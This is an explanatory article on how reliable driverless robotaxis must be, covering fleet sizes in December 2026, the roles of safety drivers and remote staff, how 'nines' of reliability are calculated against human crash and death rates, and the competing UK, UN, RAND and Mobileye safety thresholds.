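# Six-nines reliability in autonomous driving, and why people still supervise and rollouts stay gradual

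## What does a driverless car do by itself, and which people still stand behind it?

A driverless car does all the driving, from watching the road to steering and braking, with no human in the vehicle able or required to take over. Most of those in public service are robotaxis, which companies operate and passengers hail through an app. As of December 2026, thousands of them carry riders in American, Chinese and Gulf cities. The companies still keep people on hand and open new areas gradually because of concerns about reliability, which engineers often count in "nines". A system with six nines succeeds 99.9999% of the time, or fails once in a million tries. Whether a car can reach six nines depends partly on which work it does and which work people still do for it.

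The hardware and software that drive the car are called the automated driving system (ADS). Many times a second, the system perceives, predicts and plans. To perceive, it measures the surroundings with sensors and uses software to sort the measurements into lanes, vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and debris. It then predicts where each moving thing will be over the next few seconds. Finally, it plans a path and a speed that keep clear of all of them and turns that plan into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. Waymo, the Alphabet company with the largest American fleet, equips its cars with radar, cameras, microphones and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. In Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), Waymo's public affairs manager, Claire Sands, said that when a child steps in front of the car, the system models the scene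 in three dimensions, identifies the child, projects the child's path and steers around it. Some developers instead train one neural network to go from sensor readings to a driving path. Lautier, in *Uber, Lucid et Nuro vont retirer les opérateurs derrière leurs taxis autonomes*, describes the Californian firm Nuro's system as one of these "end-to-end" designs. Such a network still has to perceive, predict and plan, but it has no separate module for each step.

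### Driver assistance, automated driving and the operating domain

Many privately owned cars steer and brake by themselves for long stretches but are not driverless. They have driver assistance, which means a human must watch the road and remains the driver. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the human to the system. A Level 3 system may still hand control back to a human after a warning, whereas a Level 4 system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself when something goes wrong, so it needs nobody in the driver's seat. Level 5 would be Level 4 with no limits on place or weather. Robotaxis that run with nobody aboard but passengers are Level 4.

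The levels describe who is responsible for what, not how well the car drives. A car that crosses a city without a mistake is still Level 2 if a human had to be ready to take over. Industry labels tend to blur this distinction. WeRide, a Chinese operator, sells carmakers a system that it labels "L2++/L3", although SAE's scale has no plus levels. WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its quarterly filing to the Hong Kong exchange, reports more than 100,000 deliveries of that system and a fleet of about 4,100 Level 4 vehicles. Tesla sells private cars with driver assistance under the name Full Self-Driving, and it runs some Model Ys as robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. It also makes the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that Tesla aimed to deliver the first ones to private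 buyers in five Texas cities in December. The Cybercab can't be sold as a driver-assistance car because its owner has no way to take over the driving.

A Level 4 system drives only within its operating domain (the "operational design domain" in the standards), which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours its makers designed it for. A map of the service area shows only part of this domain. In San Antonio, Texas Public Radio reports, Waymo serves the airport and much of the city inside one of its ring roads, but its cars stay off the highways. Weather also limits the domain. In May, floodwater swept a Waymo off a San Antonio road. Waymo recalled vehicles and said it had fixed the problem before opening the service to all users of its app by October. Both Waymo and Tesla have so far concentrated on the sunbelt, and Waymo's northernmost market is Denver.

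Some of these limits come from permission rather than ability. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), Waymo added three South Bay districts in November to a Los Angeles service area of 210 square miles, but its cars still could not take riders to or from the city's main airport, and the company was in talks with airport officials. Other operators work within much tighter limits. In Las Vegas, the cars of Amazon's Zoox travel between fixed destinations such as hotels and the airport. A company can therefore be driverless in Las Vegas while its cars face only a small part of the city's traffic conditions, and a failure rate measured in one domain does not carry over to a wider one.

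### Four jobs, from the driver's seat to a distant desk

A safety driver is a trained person behind the wheel who watches the ADS and takes over when needed. A writer for Understanding Robots who rode in Tesla's California robotaxis found that all of them carry one, because the state's regulators have so far required it. The safety driver has full controls and a direct view of the road, and can brake or swerve within a second or two of seeing trouble. It is less certain that people will see trouble in time after hours in which nothing has happened.

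A safety monitor also rides in the car, but not behind the wheel. Tesla put monitors in the passenger seats of most of its early Texas robotaxis. A monitor can stop the car or call for help. Stopping the car in time can prevent crashes that braking would avoid, but not those where the car has to swerve, and an abrupt stop in fast traffic is itself risky. The Cybercab and the Zoox have no driver's position, so an employee riding in one ordinarily can't have more control than a monitor does.

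Remote assistance moves the person out of the car. Staff at a desk elsewhere answer the ADS's questions or suggest a path, and the ADS keeps driving. For example, if a lorry has stopped in the lane and the software cannot tell whether it is parked or waiting, a person looks at the camera pictures and confirms that the car may go round. Passengers may not notice that anyone has helped. The writer for Understanding Robots was in a Zoox when it came up to a portable sign blocking its lane, reversed about 100 feet and changed lanes, and a passenger cannot tell from such a manoeuvre whether the software worked it out alone. Remote assistance cannot prevent a collision that is about to happen, because a car at 40 miles an hour covers nearly 60 feet every second and would crash before someone at a desk had received the question and understood the scene.

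In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the car directly over a data link. In principle that person could prevent a crash, but only if they were already controlling that car, with a clear picture and very little delay. Someone who takes over after a car gets stuck is there to move it. Press reports often use "teleoperator" both for remote drivers and for people who answer questions remotely, although the difference is large for safety. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, for example, lists teleoperators among the things Waymo needs to grow, and the word alone does not make clear which job is meant.

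Once the safety driver and the safety monitor have left the car, the ADS must handle anything that happens within a few seconds by itself, however many people the company employs elsewhere. The remaining staff can shorten a blockage, send help, or stop a whole fleet after a bad event, so they can prevent a crash from being repeated but seldom act in time to prevent the first of its kind.

### Who runs driverless services in December 2026

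Waymo serves far more markets than its American rivals. Herger (2026) gave the number as 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September, in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, and as 15 on 20 October, in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. News reports since then mostly say "15 cities", but these are also metropolitan areas. "Los Angeles", for example, includes the separate cities of Torrance and Manhattan Beach. The fleet is spread very unevenly. Bloomberg estimates that Herger relayed in September put more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only about 100 each in Dallas and Nashville and dozens in Denver.

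The size of Tesla's fleet is harder to determine. The best public evidence is a Texas state register of the vehicles that each company may run without a driver. It listed 1,556 Teslas on 25 November, according to Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) reports that Tesla added a record 285 Cybercabs the next day, which would bring the total to about 1,840 if nothing else changed. But a registered car may not be in service. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) notes that the register doesn't show which city a vehicle runs in, what trips it makes, or whether a safety person rides along. Hale reports that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs. Enthusiasts' sightings are bound to miss some cars, so 518 is a minimum.

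The same caution applies to Waymo's entries. Teslarati found 1,321 Waymos on the Texas register on 17 November, but Bloomberg's September estimates for the four Texas markets add up to roughly 500. Growth over the autumn may explain part of the gap, and cars still waiting to enter service may explain the rest. November headlines about Tesla "passing" Waymo in Texas relied on this register, so they compared counts of permitted vehicles.

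Two newcomers are at earlier stages. Hyundai-backed Motional removed the safety drivers from its Las Vegas cars on 2 December. The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reports that the service, offered through the Uber app, covers the downtown district, set pick-up points on the Strip, and some shopping and entertainment areas. Uber, Nuro and the carmaker Lucid are testing cars with nobody aboard in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, but have not yet opened to the public. Lautier reports that employees will ride next and the public early in 2027, but calls that date a little optimistic.

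The main Chinese operators work on a comparable scale, and their figures come from the companies themselves. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), another Hong Kong filing, gives a target of 3,500 robotaxis by the end of the year. The company's service area in Guangzhou now exceeds 1,000 square kilometres. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) claims a "footprint" of 30 cities for its Apollo Go service. That measure is broad, since the same release describes fully driverless commercial rides in Dubai but only open-road testing in London. The release gives no fleet size.

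| Operator | Fleet | Where the public can ride | Source of the fleet figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 | 15 US metropolitan areas | The Straits Times |
| Pony AI | 2,768 on 30 September | Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Shanghai and elsewhere | Pony AI |
| WeRide | over 2,300 robotaxis on 31 October | Guangzhou, Abu Dhabi, Dubai and elsewhere | WeRide |
| Tesla | 1,556 registered in Texas on 25 November | Texas and Florida; California with a safety driver | Tesla Mag |
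| Zoox | about 100 | Las Vegas; San Francisco on a small scale, free of charge | Understanding Robots |
| Uber, Nuro and Lucid | about 100 | nowhere yet | Lautier |
| Motional | no figure found | parts of Las Vegas | – |
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | no figure in its release | Shenzhen, Dubai and elsewhere | – |

The fleet totals may include robotaxis with staff aboard. In Zagreb, for instance, Pony AI has carried passengers since April but didn't begin fully driverless trial rides until September, and those were only for invited guests.

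"Driverless" and "unsupervised", the word Tesla favours, describe the car, not the whole operation. A Motional passenger in Las Vegas rides with an empty driver's seat but can still reach a Motional employee in the city through the app or the screen. Abroad, WeRide mostly sells its technology together with remote support, while local partners pay for the cars and do the rest of the work. Such terms are also used loosely for the car itself. On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million "autonomous" miles, and Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company had not made clear whether the total included supervised miles. Tesla's first robotaxi safety report is more exact, at least for Dallas. According to Teslarati, it lists 608,130 miles there with no safety monitor between 22 January and 18 October.

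## What does "six nines" mean for a car?

The 608,130 miles that Tesla's robotaxis drove in Dallas without a monitor become a measure of reliability only when someone sets a number of failures against them. To state the result in nines, engineers take a logarithm. If a system fails with probability p on each try, its number of nines is

N = −log₁₀(p)

One failure in a thousand tries is three nines (99.9% success), and one in a million is six. Each additional nine means a tenth as many failures. The formula also gives fractional values, so two failures in a million tries come to 5.7 nines, although counting the leading nines in 99.9998% gives five.

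The formula is hard to apply to driving because it needs a "try". A telephone call is one try, but driving is continuous, so anyone who wants a figure in nines must first divide it into units, such as miles, hours, trips or single decisions. The choice of unit can change the result by several nines even if the car drives the same way.

### From uptime to crashes

People who run telephone exchanges and computer services have long used nines to measure availability, the share of time a service works. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so six nines allow about 32 seconds of downtime a year. Five nines allow a little over five minutes, and three nines nearly nine hours. *The March of Nines*, an essay on the technology blog The Technium, mentions web-hosting companies that boast of five nines and hope for six, and silicon wafer makers that count nines of purity. Self-driving engineers use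 the same phrase, "the march of nines", for the slow work of gaining one nine after another.

Availability is a poor measure of crash risk because it counts every second equally, while the danger in driving is concentrated in a few of them. A private car driven two hours a day is on the road for 730 hours a year. Six nines of availability would allow its driving system to fail for 2.6 seconds of that time, long enough for the car to travel about 150 feet at 40 miles an hour. That failure may not matter on an empty road, but it may kill someone at a pedestrian crossing.

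An outage is also temporary, and the customer can try again when it ends. The closest equivalent in driving is a car that stops and won't continue, which is a nuisance but seldom injures anyone. A company can reduce crashes by making its cars stop whenever the software's confidence is low, but this will strand more passengers. A robotaxi that never leaves the depot has no crashes but is also never available, so crashes and availability need to be measured separately.

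A working computer doesn't guarantee good driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye, distinguishes functional safety from nominal safety. Functional safety concerns faults, such as a dead sensor or a bug that halts a program, and is the only kind that uptime measures. Nominal safety concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when everything works as designed. The researchers point out that a car with flawless functional safety can still crash into everything around it because its logic is bad.

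### Human driving in nines

Human drivers are the usual benchmark, and their record shows how much the choice of unit matters. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, estimates deaths per mile traveled by all vehicles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 the year before. That is one death per 91 million miles, or 7.96 nines per mile. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle* (2026) gives a lower rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, just above eight nines. But a full year is the better basis, because the rate can vary with the season. In 2014, for example, it rose from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the last, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*.

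*The long road to autonomous vehicle safety* (2026), a post on an investors' forum, quotes NHTSA's 2024 totals for crashes of every severity: 6,180,241 crashes in about 3.29 trillion miles, or 1.88 crashes per million miles. The post calls this six nines because a million is 10⁶, but the formula gives 5.73 nines. The difference matters because 5.73 nines means almost twice as many crashes as six.

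The failure rate per trip, per year or per any other unit is the rate per mile multiplied by the number of miles in that unit. A trip of d miles therefore has log₁₀(d) fewer nines than a single mile. (Strictly, the chance of at least one failure in d miles is 1 − e^(−rd), where r is the rate per mile, but for risks this small it is almost exactly rd.) The table assumes 100 decisions per mile, trips of 10 miles, an average speed of 30 miles an hour and 10,000 miles of driving a year, which are round numbers for easy arithmetic rather than measurements. The crash figures are for 2024 and the death figures are for 2025.

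| Unit | Police-reported crashes | Nines | Deaths | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | one per 53 million | 7.73 | one per 9.1 billion | 9.96 |
| Mile | one per 533,000 | 5.73 | one per 91 million | 7.96 |
| Trip | one per 53,300 | 4.73 | one per 9.1 million | 6.96 |
| Hour | one per 17,800 | 4.25 | one per 3.0 million | 6.48 |
| Year of driving | one per 53 | 1.73 | one per 9,100 | 3.96 |

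The same human driving has fewer than two nines or almost ten, depending on the table cell. "About six nines" fairly describes both crashes per mile and deaths per hour. It also fits injuries per mile, if one accepts The Technium's rough figure of one injury collision per million miles. These are very different levels of safety. A car with exactly six nines on crashes per mile has a collision, often a minor one, every million miles, while one with six nines on deaths per hour kills someone every 30 million miles at the assumed speed.

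A robotaxi service that gives four million rides a month and succeeds on 99.9999% of them has four failures a month. Hardly anyone will notice four missed pick-ups, but four deaths would make the service about nine times as deadly per trip as the human drivers in the table.

NHTSA's total counts a collision between two cars as one crash, even though it involves two vehicles. If every crash involved exactly two vehicles, a given vehicle would be in about 3.75 crashes per million miles, or 5.43 nines. This per-vehicle figure is the fair comparison for a company that reports every collision involving one of its cars. Using the per-crash figure instead would make human drivers look better than they are. Police reports also miss many minor collisions, while a robotaxi's sensors probably record nearly all of them.

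The Technium's essay gives reliability figures for self-driving cars and human drivers that cannot be compared. It describes a self-driving car with 99% accuracy as one that needs its own remote minder, and puts a car that shares a minder with five others at 99.9%. It gives human drivers six nines per mile for injuries. If these figures were comparable, the cars would be thousands of times worse than people. But Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March, according to The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). If 99.9% meant miles without an injury, about 220,000 of those miles would have had one. The car percentages must therefore count something else, perhaps how often a car needs help.

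### Checking the figures per hour and per decision

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take it as known that an hour of human driving has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident. That is six nines per hour, or a mean time between failures of a million hours, which is 114 years of nonstop driving. No single car will drive that long, but a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day reaches a million hours in 100 days.

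They also assume an average speed of 30 miles an hour, and together the two numbers do not match the death rate on American roads. A million hours at that speed is 30 million miles. One death per 30 million miles is 3.3 per 100 million, three times the federal rate, and at today's mileage it would mean roughly 110,000 deaths a year instead of fewer than 37,000. NHTSA's quarterly rates for 2016, when the paper appeared, were also far below 3.3, ranging from 1.11 to 1.27. One death per million hours would match the 2025 rate only if drivers averaged about 90 miles an hour.

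The most likely explanation is rounding. At 30 miles an hour, the federal rate works out to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale is 10⁻⁶. That difference of half a nine matters little to the paper's argument, which is about orders of magnitude and goes on to propose a target a thousand times stricter, 10⁻⁹ per hour. But as a benchmark for comparing a real fleet with human drivers, "six nines per hour" is too loose by a factor of three, so a fleet could kill twice as many people per mile as human drivers do and still pass.

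Measuring reliability per hour also favors slow cars. With the same death rate per mile, a car averaging 15 miles an hour has 0.6 more nines per hour than a car averaging 60, because it covers a quarter of the distance. A robotaxi that spends much of its day in queues will therefore look safer per hour even if it is no safer per mile.

Reliability looks highest when failures are counted per decision. At roughly one death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions per mile, human driving has one fatal failure per ten billion decisions, which is ten nines (99.99999999%). The estimate shows how rarely human driving ends in death, but the 100 is a guess. An ADS plans many times a second. If it plans ten times a second at 30 miles an hour, it makes 1,200 plans per mile. Counting each plan as a decision would give it eleven nines even if it were exactly as deadly as a human driver.

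Errors in those plans are also correlated. If the software mistakes a cyclist for a signpost, it will probably do so again a tenth of a second later, so one error can affect dozens of consecutive plans. In other cases, the next plan corrects the error or another driver brakes, and there is no crash. The rate of bad decisions can therefore be far higher than the rate of fatal ones, for people and machines alike. A car with six nines per decision, at 100 decisions a mile, would fail about once every 10,000 miles. If each of those failures were a crash, it would crash more than 50 times as often as the average human driver.

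### Musk's eight nines

The best-known recent figure comes from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. On the company's earnings call of 22 July 2026, a Bank of America analyst asked which milestones, such as miles driven per incident, would lead Tesla to expand its robotaxi fleet faster. Musk replied that the "march of nines" was the only real constraint on growth. He added, "Ideally, you want 99.999999% reliable," which is eight nines (call transcript, Tesla 2026).

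The transcripts disagree. In the bilingual English and Chinese version, Tesla's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), the same figure is in square brackets, a common sign that the transcriber was unsure of the audio, and "march of nines" has become "March 9". Sina Finance's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript* (2026) has 99.999%, or five nines. The Sina text looks like a translation into Chinese and back, since it twice turns FSD, Tesla's abbreviation for Full Self-Driving, into "the fire department". Eight nines is the better-supported reading, though a string of nines spoken over a bad telephone line is not a precise source.

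More important, Musk did not specify the unit of measurement or what counts as a failure. Per mile, eight nines means one failure in 100 million miles, more than 250 times the 380,000 unsupervised miles that Tesla reported on the same call. If a failure means a death, the target is about 10% better than American drivers managed in 2025, but if it means any crash that police would record, the target is nearly 190 times better than their rate. Musk also said on the call that he wanted the robotaxis to harm nobody, and ideally not even run over a pet, which suggests a stricter reading than deaths alone, though he did not connect that wish to the number.

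On the same call, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said that the robotaxis had had "zero notable incidents" in those 380,000 miles, and that any reports concerned other road users hitting stationary Teslas. Excluding such crashes may well be a reasonable way to judge the software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for a similar standard, in which an automated car must never cause a crash but may still be in one, because a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop a neighbour from swerving into it. The federal totals, however, include crashes that the driver did not cause, such as being rear-ended at a red light. Leaving out other people's mistakes adds nines to a safety record, so a fair comparison has to apply the same rule to robotaxis and human drivers.

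### Which roads, and under whose rule?

Some miles are also riskier than others. The national averages in the table mix motorways with farm roads, clear afternoons with icy nights, and sober drivers with drunk ones. A robotaxi drives only on the roads and in the conditions that its operating domain allows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a developer could accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads, and a restricted domain can have that effect even if the developer doesn't intend it. The Standard reports that when Tesla opened in Miami and Houston, it kept its robotaxis to neighbourhoods with less traffic, outside the city centres. This is a sensible way to begin, but the robotaxis should then be compared with human drivers on the same quiet streets.

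Six nines seems to be shorthand among engineers and investors, not a threshold regulators have set for driverless cars. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that no standard existed for the safety of an automated car's decisions. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, did include numerical targets, but they apply to hardware faults and don't cover whether a car with working hardware drives well.

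A claim would have to be much more specific than "six nines" for an outsider to test it. For example, a company might promise no more than one police-reported crash per million miles, regardless of fault, on the surface streets of Phoenix, in all the weather in which the service runs. That rate is six nines per mile, and it is better than the national human average in the table. To compare it with human drivers in Phoenix, we would need their crash rate on the same streets.

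## How reliable does a driverless car have to be?

Even if a company kept a promise of no more than one police-reported crash per million miles in Phoenix, people might still disagree about whether that was safe enough. Some policy researchers would allow driverless cars on the road once they are slightly safer than the average driver. British law sets the standard of a careful and competent driver, and new United Nations rules require makers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Mobileye's engineers once called for a car 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

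### The average driver

If driverless cars kill fewer people per mile than the drivers they replace, every mile they take over lowers the expected number of deaths. A German government ethics commission made this a condition of licensing in 2017. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call the condition "positive risk balance". They accept it as a minimum but argue that it is hard to measure and doesn't go far enough.

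A small number of drunk or distracted drivers raise the mean crash rate, so most people can be safer than the mean. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Nees in which most respondents rated themselves above average. Overconfidence probably explains some of that, but a sober, attentive driver who switched to a robotaxi only as safe as the average driver would take on more risk.

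The average also depends on the roads and the cars. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the Turnpike, the safest. They also imagine a driverless fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, entirely because every car has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Human drivers would have even fewer deaths in the same cars, so the fleet would beat the average driver even though its computer drives worse than a person.

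### A careful and competent driver

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to frame its safety principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that road safety in Great Britain will be better than it would be without them. A fleet could meet the first standard but not the second. If cheap robotaxis drew passengers away from trains, the extra traffic could cause more deaths even if each car drove as well as a careful person.

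The Department for Transport published draft principles on 17 June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Act permits a higher standard, but the department chose to require that automated vehicles be as safe as a careful and competent driver. It argues that such a driver is already better than average, that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that demanding one would delay the benefits. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some respondents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, says the consultation closes on 9 September and expects the final statement to go before Parliament next year. Ministers cannot authorise vehicles under the Act until both Houses have approved the statement.

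The draft sets no failure rate. Its ten principles mostly describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The first British fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, local crash records are unreliable, and nobody can count a fleet's crashes before letting it onto the road.

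Examiners can test behaviour in advance. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a test that would compare automated lane-keeping systems with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. But a driving test works for people partly because examiners can assume a lot about anyone who passes. A learner who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a green coat. Examiners can't assume the same of software, so the department is making a large assumption when it expects a fleet of cars that behave well in tests to be as safe as careful drivers.

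### Free of unreasonable risk

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need an audited safety management system for the product's whole life and must keep monitoring and reporting on performance after release (UN News, 2026). The British consultation gave early 2027 as the expected date for the rules to come into force.

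The forum adopted two texts. One covers vehicle approval and, according to the database GlobalAutoRegs, is number 185 in the UN's series. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology, in the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

Koopman and Widen describe "absence of unreasonable risk" as the prevailing criterion in both the United States and the EU. It covers hazards that a crash average would miss, but a manufacturer and a regulator may disagree about what counts as unreasonable. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January draft of the UN rules also required a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This comparison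 leaves less room for disagreement. It also makes the British and UN standards close, and the department gives this alignment as one reason for not setting a higher standard.

### RAND's case for early release

Waiting for a very safe car also leads to deaths, because ordinary crashes continue in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report from the American research institute RAND, tries to estimate how many. It compares releasing automated cars to consumers once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Its model projects road deaths over several decades, based on factors including how quickly people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve, how much people drive, and how much safer ordinary cars become.

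RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios RAND ran. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than people, become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of American miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Across the scenarios, early release saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions. In the long term, waiting never resulted in fewer deaths, and in some cases it resulted in over half a million more.

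Very little of this gain comes from the initial 10% improvement. If such cars drove 1% of American miles, they would prevent about 37 of roughly 37,000 deaths a year. Most of the gain comes from decades of driving by much better cars, so the argument depends on early release bringing those cars sooner. RAND expects this because the software learns from miles on the road, and small test fleets with safety drivers collect miles slowly. That is plausible, but it is an assumption of the model, and a company can also collect miles by expanding in stages. The scenarios' timeline is also out of date, because consumers could not buy such cars in 2020.

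A 10% margin is also no bigger than the difference between the national death rates for early 2026 and all of 2025. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

### Objections to early release

Early crashes may reduce public trust in driverless cars. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right threshold probably lay somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, gives some support to her worry because it suspended operations after a serious crash in San Francisco in October 2023. But Waymo carried on, so the crash did not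 stop the whole industry.

Another objection concerns who bears the risk. Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, a cyclist beside it hasn't chosen to take that risk. Koopman and Widen quote an example from the researcher Noah Goodall in which automated cars reduce total deaths by 900, killing 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. A 2020 European Commission ethics report recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if the total falls. The British draft is weaker, since it only rules out a "disproportionate" increase for any group.

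Koopman and Widen also object to exposing today's road users to extra danger so that future ones will be safer. This objection applies fully to a company that releases cars worse than human drivers in the hope that they will improve. It is weaker against RAND's proposal, which requires the cars to be 10% safer than human drivers at release. Some groups could still be worse off from the start even if the cars are safer on average, so regulators would need separate crash rates for pedestrians, cyclists and passengers.

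The law does not let drivers offset one harm against another either. Koopman and Widen write that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide." If a robotaxi runs a red light and kills somebody, they argue, its maker should answer for it as a human driver would, however safe the fleet is on average. They also want a company's cars to do better than human drivers both in all crashes and in the crashes where the cars are at fault. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind twice as often as a human-driven car without ever being legally to blame.

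### Mobileye's fleet argument

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one death per billion hours because they assumed that society would demand it of machines. They took the figure from airbags and aviation. In aviation, it is roughly the hourly chance that a wing falls off an aircraft in flight. If every American car met that target while averaging 30 miles an hour, about 110 people would die on the roads each year.

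Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and one of the paper's authors, later gave a more commercial reason. Spencer (2021), in *Intel outlines AV limits of perception*, reports his calculation:

- Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about six million crashes, or one per 500,000 miles.
- If a driver is at fault in half of them, that is one at-fault crash per million miles.
- At an average of 20 miles an hour, a million miles takes 50,000 hours.
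- A fleet of 50,000 cars, all driving, would therefore cause one crash every hour.

Shashua thought that no business could sustain this and that regulators would not approve it, so the cars had to be 1,000 times better. The fleet would then cause a crash about every six weeks.

The calculation understates how often human drivers cause crashes, because a typical crash involves two vehicles. If one of the two drivers is at fault each time, drivers cause one crash per 500,000 miles rather than one per million, and the fleet would cause two crashes an hour. In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Shashua reaches 50,000 hours differently, by assuming a speed of 10 miles an hour and leaving fault out. He calls the six million crashes "accidents with injuries" there, but the federal total of about six million covers crashes of every severity, so many of the crashes in his example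 would be minor.

Even with these errors corrected, a small crash rate multiplied by a large fleet gives frequent crashes. But 50,000 human drivers covering the same hours would also cause a crash every hour. Replacing them with equally good robots would leave the number of victims unchanged, and robots ten times better would prevent nine crashes in ten. Shashua concedes in the Mobileye post that making all cars ten times better would be a huge achievement for society. But the operator of 100,000 robotaxis, each driving five hours a day, would still have a crash every day, which he calls unbearable "both financially and publicly".

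The financial half of this argument is doubtful. A larger fleet pays for more crashes but also collects more fares, and a company whose cars crash a tenth as often should pay less per ride. The public half is stronger. When 50,000 people drive, each answers for their own crashes under their own insurance policy, and one person's mistake tells us little about how the others drive. Every car in a robotaxi fleet runs much the same software, so a crash may reveal a defect in all of them, and reporters, courts and regulators know which company to hold responsible. Koopman and Widen add that a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company could withdraw it.

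If the threshold depends on how many crashes one company can tolerate, it also rises with the size of the company's fleet. Suppose an operator can tolerate one at-fault crash every three months. With 100,000 cars driving five hours a day, it needs cars about 900 times better than Shashua's human figure. With 4,000 cars, about the size of Waymo's fleet, driving ten hours a day, it needs cars only about 70 times better. But the danger a given car poses to a pedestrian doesn't depend on how many cars the company runs. So 1,000 times better is a reasonable planning figure for a very large operator, but it has no special status as a public safety standard. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has contributors from Mobileye, sets a lower goal of one to ten million hours between collisions, or 20 to 200 times Shashua's figure.

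### Failures that an average can hide

Mobileye has since changed its demand. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the system's mean time between failures to be at least as long as that of human drivers, with no mention of 1,000. The system must also eliminate unreasonable risk, and the company must be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable.

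The second requirement covers events so rare that they barely affect the average. Shashua's example, in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, is a baby lying on the road. Suppose a car meets one every ten billion miles and its software always fails to stop. At the 2025 American rate, about 110 people die over that distance in ordinary traffic, so the defect would add less than 1% to those deaths. A car could have this defect and still halve the death rate. Yet any careful driver would stop for the baby, and few people would excuse the failure because the car was safer on average.

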